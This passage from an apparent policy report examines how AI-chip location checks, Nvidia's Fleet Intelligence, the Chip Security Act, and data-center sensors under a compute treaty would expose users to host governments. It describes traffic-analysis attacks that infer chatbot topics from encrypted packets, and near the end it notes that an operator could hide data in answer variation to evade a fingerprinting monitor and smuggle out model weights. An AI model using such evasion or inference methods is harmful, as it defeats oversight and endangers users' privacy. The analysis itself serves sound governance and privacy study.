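A treaty could also lower the threshold for one dangerous subject only. The 2023 US order set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequence data at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for other models, because such models might help someone design a biological weapon. On the assumptions used above, about 43 chips could reach that figure in 90 days for roughly $500,000. Few organizations train models on biological sequences, so the rule would still cover a small group. But to apply it, a monitor has to know what data each small developer is using, which is more intrusive than knowing how many operations its chips performed.

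## Two other views: hosts already see this data, or foreign access is the larger threat

Critics and designers of monitoring disagree about how much a treaty would reveal, but most of them make two assumptions that could be wrong. They assume that the host government would learn something new, and that this government is the one to worry about. Some authoritarian governments already collect a great deal of information about computing, and Chinese officials see the greater danger in foreign states, which design the chips and might send the inspectors.

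### What China and Russia can already see

Someone who thinks a treaty would change little could point to the filings China already requires from companies. Since March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has required major platforms to register recommendation systems that could affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization". *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how companies file key details and self-assessments and update them when a system changes. Later rules for AI-generated media and generative AI services added identity verification, content controls and human review of politically sensitive functions. A major update can trigger a security review, so officials can examine how a company has set up its AI as well as what the AI produces.

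Beijing also knows who is buying foreign AI chips legally. In July 2026, officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200 data center chips. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The state planning agency must approve each purchase (Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*). For these chips, a treaty registry would largely duplicate a list the government already has.

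The evidence of state influence over cloud operators is less direct. Chinese law holds internet companies responsible for what their users post, and companies have employed thousands of censors, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. Some of the same companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, rent out computing power. Companies so exposed to their regulators would find it hard to refuse them a customer's records, but this is an inference from how the state treats social media. It doesn't establish that officials routinely inspect customers' work in the cloud.

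Russia relies more on interception. Its security service, the FSB, has run a system called SORM since the mid-1990s. The Insider reports that SORM tracks browsing history, records every call and text message, and stores the data for years. Software now transcribes phone calls in real time, and the authorities compare phone locations with footage from facial recognition cameras.

A government with broad powers to collect data may still make little use of it. By May 2026, Russia had connected only about 7 percent of its 15 million cameras to AI. The FSB also commissioned software to pick out activists from news coverage and forecast protests, but the contractor never finished it.

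### What a treaty would add

A treaty is responsible only for what it lets a host government learn beyond what the government could have learned anyway, which could be called added visibility. Differences in the cost, speed and reliability of getting the data also count, since police may struggle to get a record from a reluctant company.

By this test, a count of chips adds little in China, except where companies have smuggled the chips in. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder and executives of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to supply servers worth more than €2.5 billion to Chinese customers through front companies. If foreign inspectors found such chips and reported them through the host, Beijing might learn of purchases that its own approval system had missed.

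A customer registry would add to what host governments already see by linking named customers to the amount of computing they use, in one format for every provider. China's algorithm filings describe products, and its purchase approvals record the number of chips. Russia's SORM system monitors communications.

The records might also be more accurate than anything the host has now. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that authoritarian governments often deceive themselves. Local officials hide incidents or exaggerate threats, depending on whether their superiors want stability or vigilance. Under a treaty, foreign experts with no such incentive would check what companies declare, and a host that received the results would have a better picture of its industry than its officials could provide.

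In a country like Russia, the government would probably gain the most new information from monitoring inside data centers. Suppose a law firm encrypts its files and processes them on rented chips. Someone intercepting the firm's internet connection could see when it connected and roughly how much data it sent, but not what the files contained. Someone with a network tap next to the chips and the right key could learn much more.

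Foreign-run data centers matter for a similar reason. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* explains that many governments that want "sovereign" AI still depend on US or Chinese companies for chips and cloud services. The United Arab Emirates, which has a long history of spying on human rights defenders, announced a large AI infrastructure project with the United States in May 2025. A foreign operator might resist informal requests from Emirati police, but it would find it harder to refuse a national authority collecting declarations under a treaty that the operator's own government had signed.

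Some of this information will exist even without a treaty. Under a US rule announced in November 2026, data centers anywhere in the world need a US licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China and several other countries (CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026)). To comply, operators will have to find out who their biggest customers are.

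A treaty would also make data collection more legitimate. An international duty to collect data could weaken objections from foreign companies and other governments, even though it doesn't change what a government can see.

More data would not necessarily help a government find its opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with 99 percent accuracy. It would catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Better software would reduce the errors, but its targets would also change their behavior. AI is much more reliable when the state already has a suspect. A customer registry would therefore help a government check what a known dissident's organization was doing, but would do little to help it find unknown dissidents.

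The claim that hosts already see this data is fairly convincing for chip ownership in China. It is much weaker for the work of cloud customers, and weaker still for countries that collect little now. A treaty would add most to what a government can see in a country with no algorithm registry and no routine interception, probably a democracy with working courts. A later autocratic government would inherit the records, although it might have other ways to build up its surveillance. Russia, for example, shared technology with the Iranian mobile operator Ariantel to help Iran build its own version of SORM.

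### China's dispute with Nvidia over the H20

The fear of foreign access is already affecting the chip trade. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a less powerful chip that the company designed for China to comply with US export controls. The regulator was concerned that outsiders could use hidden access to track the chips and turn them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported.

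The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), contained no technical evidence. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and said that unnamed US AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. The lawmakers' main proposal was the Chip Security Act, a bill to require ways of checking that exported chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers could use backdoors to switch on microphones or collect data.

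Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. Its security chief, David Reber, then argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips did not have such features and never should. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government project that offered strong encryption but kept a way in for the authorities. Researchers soon found flaws that would have let others tamper with it. Reber was responding both to Chinese officials who suspected the chips contained such controls and to some in Washington who wanted them added.

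His denial concerned chips as Nvidia made them in 2025. A treaty might require the company to add location checks or remote licensing. The host would then know that the chips had such a control and would ask who could use it.

Chinese authorities soon discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In a filing the following May, NVIDIA (2026) told investors that the US proposals had led China to question the chip publicly, and that this put off customers. The bill had not become law, so a proposal for mandatory tracking was enough to damage trust.

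In January 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that Chinese customs officers had orders to keep out the more powerful H200. Beijing relaxed its position that summer, and by August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026)). The United States had approved up to 100,000 for each company. In November, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data center computing in China for the coming quarter (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)).

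None of these accounts reports that the regulator found a backdoor. China also has a commercial reason to keep Nvidia out. According to Now Finance, Beijing wanted companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland to support Chinese chipmakers. Still, the warning was especially strong for government work, as one would expect if officials really feared spying. Both motives were probably present, and a treaty negotiator would have trouble telling them apart.

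The wider dispute over export controls has continued. In July 2026, members of the US Congress were preparing to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to the annual defense bill. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy objected to "weaponising" trade and technology (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). When the November rule on computing services came out, China's foreign ministry called such restrictions "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua (2026), *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*). Congress was still negotiating the Act later that month (Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

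### The case in Chinese state media

CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, has published two attacks on the bill that a Chinese negotiator could easily reuse against treaty monitoring. In the opinion piece *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, Durdu argues that hackers could exploit tracking features and that allies would lose trust in US hardware. Her objection to "unchecked surveillance" resembles that of Western civil libertarians. She would prefer trackers attached to shipments, which show where a package went and require nothing to be built into the chip.

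CGTN's *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* treats those same shipment trackers as part of the threat. It groups the bill with earlier US surveillance projects, including the Clipper chip and PRISM, the program for collecting data from technology companies that Edward Snowden exposed. It also says the bill contains a remote kill switch, which is an overstatement. According to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill would require tracking and "leaves the door open" to further measures, which could include kill switches.

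Neither piece applies its standard to China, where The Insider counts more than 600 million street cameras. But this inconsistency doesn't make the technical worry false. Nvidia also says that hackers and hostile states would welcome a built-in control. And foreign officials don't need to break in if the treaty gives them access. Iraq made this kind of complaint in the 1990s, when it accused UN weapons inspectors of spying for the United States.

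A treaty could expose computers that are now beyond foreign reach. The Insider reports that authoritarian governments run their surveillance AI on networks that aren't connected to the internet, where remote tracking and shutdown can't work. If a treaty covered those computers, monitoring them would require inspectors or sensors on site. A host's security services may therefore have more to lose from a treaty than from the Chip Security Act.

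### How fear of foreign spying can strengthen the host

Suppose a treaty calls for a sealed sensor in every large data center. A host that suspects espionage might ask to examine the design, install the device itself, hold the encryption keys, keep the data inside the country and accompany every inspector. Each request is a reasonable precaution against a foreign intelligence service, but together they would give the host's officials the access that critics of surveillance fear.

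The advice from China's security ministry follows this pattern. It recommended that people in sensitive posts use Chinese-controlled chips and operating systems, check device logs regularly and monitor for abnormal traffic. These measures make sense as a defence against foreign spies, but the logs and traffic records also show what the computer's users have been doing. If a treaty's location checks or licences ran on chips the host controlled, the host could change how they worked.

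Governments have used similar arguments to justify controlling the internet. China announced in 2010 that it would pursue "cyber sovereignty", and Russia later passed laws to build a sovereign internet while blocking social media and messaging apps. But democracies also want to depend less on foreign technology, and Just Security accepts that states have a genuine interest in controlling how sensitive government data moves. Negotiators could not dismiss every demand for such control as an excuse for repression.

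A foreign intelligence service could seldom arrest a journalist who used a data center, but her own government could. Moving the records from foreign to domestic control would therefore protect company designs and military projects but put the journalist in more danger.

Pass-or-fail results would ease this conflict. A host worried about stolen secrets will want to read each message before it goes to the treaty body. That would expose users if the message were a full activity log, but not if it were only the word "pass" or "fail".

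## What chip location checks reveal about the people using the chips

A location check produces something close to the bare "pass" or "fail" that would protect both a host's secrets and its citizens' privacy. It is also more developed than most of the equipment a treaty would need. Nvidia already offers software that can indicate which country a chip is in, and Congress may soon require location checks or an equivalent for AI chips that leave the United States. The check itself reveals little about anyone, and most of the privacy risk comes from the sales records and customer lists that an official can use to identify whose chip it is.

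### How the timing works

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known place. The server sends a random number, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance, and the chip signs the number with its secret key to prove which chip is replying. The server then multiplies half the round-trip time by the signal's speed to get the greatest possible distance to the chip.

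Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes 1 millisecond to travel from a server to the chip and back, the chip is within 100 km of the server, in a circle of about 31,000 square km, roughly the size of Belgium. A 5-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 500 km, in a circle about as large as Turkey. With several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

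These distances are upper limits. Cables bend, and routers and the chip take time to respond, so a slow reply may come from a nearby chip. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but making it look nearer would require the secret key or a faster route. Radio signals, for example, travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, which would extend the 1-millisecond limit to 150 km.

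Detecting smuggled chips doesn't require locating them precisely. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a signal in fiber needs at least 20 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was an early detailed treatment of chip location checks. They treated proving that a chip is outside a forbidden country as a separate problem from finding a chip that could be anywhere. They thought chip designers should probably add the first ability as soon as possible, but that the second still had unresolved problems. This is mildly reassuring about surveillance, because police would need the second ability to find a hidden machine.

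### Why regulators prefer the vaguer method

The 2024 paper compared timing with two more familiar ways of locating a device. The table adds physical inspection.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 3 to 100 meters | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal, and reception indoors is unreliable |
| Network-based methods, such as nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi | 50 to 500 meters | They depend on insecure public infrastructure |
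| Timing | 10 to 1,000 km | It needs secure servers in many places |
| Physical inspection | The exact building and rack | Visits are expensive, and inspectors see the site and its staff |

The two remote methods that would reveal the most about a chip's owner are also the easiest to fake, so a regulator has a practical reason to choose the remote method that reveals the least.

A more recent study, *Tracking AI Chips* by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, supports that choice. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published it in October 2026, and Feldgoise explained the findings in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?* *Tracking AI Chips* addresses smuggling, which by one estimate brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

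The CSET team reviewed five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite, network and timing checks. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what these two methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than timing checks. CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine timing checks with a small number of inspections.

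None of the four criteria concerns the privacy of the people using the chips. The study was also about smuggling. Brass and Aarne thought timing checks combined with a central chip registry would make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state opponents, but a treaty would face stronger opponents, which might well be states.

At best, the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a signal round trip of about a third of a millisecond. In a large city, a circle that size could contain dozens of data centers.

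### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, the location tool closest to wide use, collects much more than location. NVIDIA introduced it in December 2025 as optional software for companies that manage many chips. It can use network delays to estimate which country a chip is in, The Decoder reported, citing Reuters.

Nvidia says a small program on each server sends measurements to the company's cloud service. Newer chips also sign a description of their own configuration, which a separate service checks daily or on demand and marks as a pass or fail. The program can't change how a chip works, and Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it sends.

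Nvidia receives much more than the pass or fail result of a location check. The data listed in Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* include each chip's serial number, the server's name and public internet address, and the time the machine last started. The software also takes regular readings of power, memory use, traffic between chips and the activity of the circuits that do most AI arithmetic. Nvidia suggests energy readings can help show "which workloads or tenants consume the most power". The list includes no prompts, files or model weights. It also has no separate field for location, although a public internet address often shows roughly where a server is.

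On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software, but gave no start date. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time. Customers are to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

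Companies that need the chips can't easily refuse location checks. A sales executive at a US reseller with a branch in Malaysia said his firm would adopt Nvidia's software if promising to do so helped its customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Nvidia also now requires neoclouds to hand over lists of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. It reportedly requires foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China too, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. To show that it meets this threshold, a provider has to know where its customers come from.

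Nvidia could therefore soon hold serial numbers, internet addresses and customer names for many of the same machines. None of these reports indicates that it has combined these records or given them to a host government. But an operator that has to compile this information for Nvidia will have it on file if its own government asks for it.

### How a joined record could identify a small laboratory

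Suppose a country has 20,000 AI chips, and a government official wants to know who is using 64 of them. Location checks show that the 64 chips have responded every day since March from within 100 km of the capital. Several hundred organizations in that area use AI chips, so she can't tell who is using these 64.

The signatures identify the individual chips, and a registry matches them to serial numbers. The seller's records show that a local cloud provider bought eight servers containing those chips for its only data center in the capital. That leaves one building and 40 possible users. The provider's records show that it rents all eight servers to a six-person laboratory that studies satellite images of prison camps.

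| Record | What the official learns | Possible users |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | 64 chips are online near the capital | Several hundred |
| Serial numbers and sales records | One cloud provider keeps them in one building | 40 |
| Customer and server records | The laboratory's name and billing contact | 1 |

She still doesn't know what the laboratory is computing. If she also had readings like those in Fleet Intelligence, she could see that the laboratory's chips were unusually busy in the ten days before it published a report.

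An official who already had the customer records could find the laboratory without a location check. The check would add current confirmation that the chips are still there and switched on. This matters more if the laboratory owns its chips. If it bought them second-hand and moved them to another city after a police visit, the original sales record would not help, but a location check would show that the chips had moved and roughly where. Brass and Aarne list detecting such moves among the method's uses.

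A region alone can also identify who is using a chip. If a university has the only advanced AI chips in a remote province, a record of a chip being online in that province identifies the university.

Even if the host government never received the results of the location checks, it might learn which buildings contain AI chips. It, or anyone else who monitors the country's internet traffic, could look for connections to the treaty's timing servers. Encryption would hide what the chips sent but not where the messages came from, and sending them through relays would add delay and spoil the measurement. The connections would identify a laboratory that keeps chips on its own premises, but for a data center that rents to many customers, they would reveal only the data center's address, not who was using the chips.

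### What the Chip Security Act would let the US government collect

The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. Later versions allow more time and more methods. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defense bill, would give the Commerce Department a year. Exporters could use site audits, written assurances from a US company that controls the chips, timing checks, or any other method the department found reliable.

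The department could keep a record of the location and "current end-user" of every covered chip, and could require anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips to supply the information. In effect, the Act would authorize the US government to link each chip's location to the identity of its user. The text doesn't define "end-user", so it's unclear whether the record in the example would name only the cloud provider that runs the chips or also the laboratory that rents them.

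The Commerce Department might not receive every location reading, because the text lets it require reports only when a check fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the version that a House committee approved in March to require about 10 full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. A staff that small would have to rely heavily on companies' reports.

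Huizenga's text gives host governments no right to the record, but it sets no date for deleting the record and doesn't forbid the department from sharing it with them.

The Act also leaves open whether the department could monitor what chips are doing. Under one clause, nothing in the section directs the department to require features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that seriously weaken its security. The department might still choose to require such features, and the clause doesn't mention monitoring workloads. Later reviews would have to consider ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and some ways of detecting unauthorized use would involve examining workloads. When the department adds requirements after those reviews, it must give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality, which would weigh against such monitoring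 without prohibiting it.

The Act wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, so the U.S. government would collect data only on chips in other countries. That separation would disappear under a treaty that bound all its members equally if each government kept the record for its own territory.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to attach it to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The final wording may differ from the June text.

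Feasibility is no longer much of an obstacle to the checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the checks (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Engineers have also demonstrated timing checks on Nvidia's H100 chips (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026).

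### Privacy objections and the replies

Some opponents have compared location checks to spyware. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that supports the bill, replies that software for timing checks would confirm only a chip's approximate region and wouldn't let anyone see what models the chip is training or what data it is processing. This is a good answer about the check itself, but it doesn't cover the record of users that the Commerce Department could build around the check.

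The same group argues that chip companies already collect far more invasive data about their customers, including power use and temperature. That is true of Fleet Intelligence, so the Act's location data would be a small addition. But if companies meet a modest location requirement by installing a tool that collects dozens of other readings, the requirement will also spread the more invasive collection. Regulators could avoid this by accepting a separate program that only answers timing challenges.

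Brass and Aarne stress consent, saying the methods they discuss wouldn't allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring" because the checks let owners prove a claim about where their chips are. Owners can refuse to answer, but refusing becomes very hard once the law treats silence as a sign of smuggling or a supplier makes the software a condition of sale. Brass and Aarne also describe how regulators might later disable chips outside an approved region, which would give regulators control as well as information.

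### How much detail a treaty needs

Export control researchers distinguish between verifying where a chip is, who is using it, and what it is being used for. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats each as a category with its own methods. A treaty that requires checks on a chip's location doesn't necessarily need checks on its user or purpose.

If the treaty limited how many AI chips each country could have, its monitors would need to know only which country each chip was in. If it limited what could happen at declared data centers, the monitors would need to confirm that the declared chips were still there. Timing checks can't distinguish two buildings a few miles apart, so the monitors would also have to visit sometimes. Neither rule would require them to know who rented the chips. Searching for undeclared clusters is harder, and timing checks would help little,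 because a government hiding chips could keep them from responding.

For a declared site, the treaty body could receive a count instead of a list. If a data center declared 20,000 chips and 19,970 responded correctly, the treaty body would learn only that 30 had failed. After allowing time for repairs, it would ask for the serial numbers of any still failing, and the other chips would stay anonymous. A trusted system would first have to check each chip's signature, since otherwise one chip could respond for several.

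The checks also needn't be constant. About 12 weekly checks would fall within a 90-day training run, while hourly checks would show when a small laboratory switched its machines on and off. The timing should be unpredictable, however. Rehman argues that the Act's "periodic" inspections would let owners move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived.

Tracing a missing chip to its buyer would still require sales records. Manufacturers and sellers already have these records and could answer questions about individual missing chips, so the national authorities under the treaty would not each need a copy of the whole list.

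## What sensors and stored records inside data centers reveal

A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is doing, so monitors enforcing a limit on training would need evidence from inside data centers. That evidence could be as crude as an electricity reading or as personal as a record of what someone asked a chatbot. A host government would learn almost nothing from the crudest measurements, but those are also the easiest for an operator to manipulate, so verifiers have a reason to ask for more detailed evidence.

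### Electricity meters

A treaty body could use power readings to check that a declared data center is about as busy as its operator says. Heavy power use at an undeclared building might point to hidden chips, and infrared images could show the heat they give off. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would stop dangerous training but let existing chatbots keep running. According to its notes, power, heat and network bandwidth at the edge of a site provide only "some clues" about the work inside. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm about training.

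A site's power use is the total drawn by thousands of chips as they switch between heavy work, lighter work and idling. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes software that predicts this total from the requests a chatbot service receives, with a typical error in energy use below 5 percent for most setups. A host could try to do the reverse and estimate from power use how busy the service was each hour, but it would not learn who was using it. If only one laboratory occupied the building, the meter would show when that laboratory was working. The local electricity company already has that reading, so a treaty would add very little.

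### Readings from individual chips

Sensors on individual chips can distinguish training from other work. The software Ansari described was 95 percent accurate, but it had been tested only on cooperative users. In two 2026 studies, researchers built their own software and tried to fool it by disguising training as other work.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect AI training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects some of the same readings. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, chatbot use and unrelated work such as video rendering, then disguised training in 20 ways. The best version of their software detected at least 90 percent of the training under 15 of the 20 disguises.

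An operator could fake these readings, because they pass through software it controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables. They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent.

| Study | Measurements | Overall accuracy | Accuracy against the hardest disguises |
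|---|---|---|---|
| Software described by Ansari | Power, network and processor readings | 95% | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings on nine chip models, once a second | 98.2% | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | External probe on a single H200 chip | 97% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses similar measurements to check an operator's account of what a chip was doing.

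A host could use these systems to learn when a customer's chips were busy and whether the customer was training a model, even though none of the systems reads prompts, files or model weights. It might also learn which model the customer was using. *Energon* (2025) reports that popular language models each produced a distinct pattern of power use on data center chips. A government that had banned an uncensored foreign model could use such patterns to look for data centers running it.

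False alarms could also expose customers. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the software misclassified about 3 percent of other work as training. At that rate, if 20,000 chips were all running chatbots, it would flag about 600 of them. Monitors could raise the threshold for an alarm, but they would then miss more real training. Or they could investigate, which might give host officials a reason to examine the work of a customer who had done nothing wrong.

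A treaty should specify what a sensor measures and how often. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, but their accuracy barely changed when they used only one reading in 256. Rahman and Tajdari needed only one reading a second. Very fast sensors might pick up traces of the text that a model is processing, though this risk is clearer for traffic between chips.

### Taps between chips

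A network tap would help monitors confirm that a group of chips ran only the declared program. In the design by Baker and colleagues, the tap records a sample that includes the small programs that tell the chips what to do. Trusted computers then compare the sample with the operator's declaration, but Baker and colleagues call the central step of this comparison an unsolved problem.

The taps could not record everything, because the traffic through one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. Sampling the traffic would keep most conversations out of the records, but a host official who controlled the sampling could aim it at one customer's servers.

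Removing the readable text from the sample might not keep that text private. Many leading language models contain groups of specialized subnetworks, called experts, and send each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested whether a record of the experts used reveals the text. They took an open OpenAI model with 32 experts in each of its 24 layers and trained a second program to guess the text from these records alone. The program recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens in 32-token passages. Nuriyev and Kulp concluded that operators should protect such records as carefully as the text.

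The experiment started with a perfect record of the expert choices in every layer, which a real tap or power sensor might not obtain. Nuriyev and Kulp tested only short passages, and trained and tested the program on the same model. But operators often place different experts on different chips, so a log of which chip was active at each moment might contain part of that record. Treaty drafters could therefore be badly wrong to describe such a log as harmless technical data.

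Monitors might not need to record the traffic. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the data center, fast enough to carry text but too slow for the group to join a large training run efficiently. Inspectors would need to see the equipment and make sure nobody changed it, but they would not need access to code. A host could learn the network's layout from these inspections, but almost nothing about the users.

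### Encrypted traffic on the outside link

A tap on the data center's connection to the internet could measure how much data goes in and out. An hourly total would reveal little about anyone, but a record of individual packets could reveal a lot, even when the packets are encrypted.

Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time, and the sizes and timing of the packets vary with the answer. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied what an observer could learn from these patterns. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained software to pick out the money laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic. On a measure that penalizes both missed conversations and false alarms, with 100 percent as a perfect score, the software scored above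 98 percent for 17 of the models, 82 to 84 percent for Google's Gemini models, and 71 to 78 percent for Amazon's Nova models.

McDonald and Bar Or list government agencies among the possible observers and political dissent among the topics observers might look for. For 17 models, they projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the chosen topic, the software could find 5 to 20 percent of those conversations without any false alarms.

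That projection is uncertain because about 11,700 unrelated questions are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of one in 5,000. At that rate, an observer would get 10 to 40 false alarms for every conversation correctly flagged. Such flags would be a poor basis for an arrest, but a government might still use them to decide whom to watch more closely.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. Their software identified the model with 97.7 percent accuracy. It identified which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent with 76.7 percent accuracy, compared with about 17 percent for guessing, and which of ten types of task a team of AI agents was working on with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. In each test the software chose from a short list of known answers, whereas real users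 could be doing almost anything. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an earlier study by Weiss and colleagues that reconstructed 27 percent of a chatbot's answers and inferred the topic of 53 percent.

Providers have introduced some protections since the Microsoft study. McDonald and Bar Or tested three: adding random padding, sending several words together and inserting extra packets. Each made the software less accurate, but none stopped the leak.

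A government that already intercepts its citizens' internet connections, as Russia does, could attempt this kind of analysis without a treaty. A tap at the data center would also capture foreign users' traffic and let the government collect every user's traffic in one place. The government would usually need other records to match a conversation to a person.

### Fingerprinting everything that goes in and out

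*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more thorough use of the outside link. A device would read traffic after the data center has removed the internet encryption and turn each piece of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that nobody can convert back into the original. It would send the Verifier only the hashes, and the operator would keep the readable data.

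The Verifier would later choose some of the fingerprints at random. The operator would send the matching prompts and answers to a secure facility, which would re-run the work and check whether it produced the same fingerprints. The facility would not show the text to the Verifier. If the checks succeeded often enough, the Verifier could conclude that the operator had declared its work truthfully.

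The device would contain no processor that both sides have to trust. Each side would supply some of the parts, and glass splitters in the optical cables would let the other side check a copy of the signal. The Verifier would still have to trust the secure facility and know that no other cable or radio link left the building. Users would have to trust the operator, and anyone who could make it hand over data, with their readable conversations.

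Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage cost for a data center with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assumed that the operator sends every token separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting. A year of output would take up about 1,260 petabytes, and the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. They describe this as a pessimistic upper limit. The text alone, at about four bytes per token, would fit on drives costing roughly €450,000. Storage cost would therefore not deter a government that wanted to keep a year of chatbot answers.

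If each fingerprint covered only a single token, the Verifier could identify the token by comparing its fingerprint with those of all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues recommend grouping at least ten tokens together, or making each fingerprint cover many packets. With either precaution, the fingerprints would be of little use to a foreign spy, or to a host government that had only the fingerprints.

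Nobody has built the full device, and its design has a gap that could lead monitors to ask for more data. Chatbot answers vary slightly from one run to the next, and an operator could hide information in that variation. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues considered, an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a cluster of 200,000 chips in less than three days. They suggest making the answers exactly repeatable, which would close much of the gap without collecting more data from users. As a further defense, they plan to add taps inside the data center, which would create another set of sensitive records.

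### Why monitors may need users' conversations

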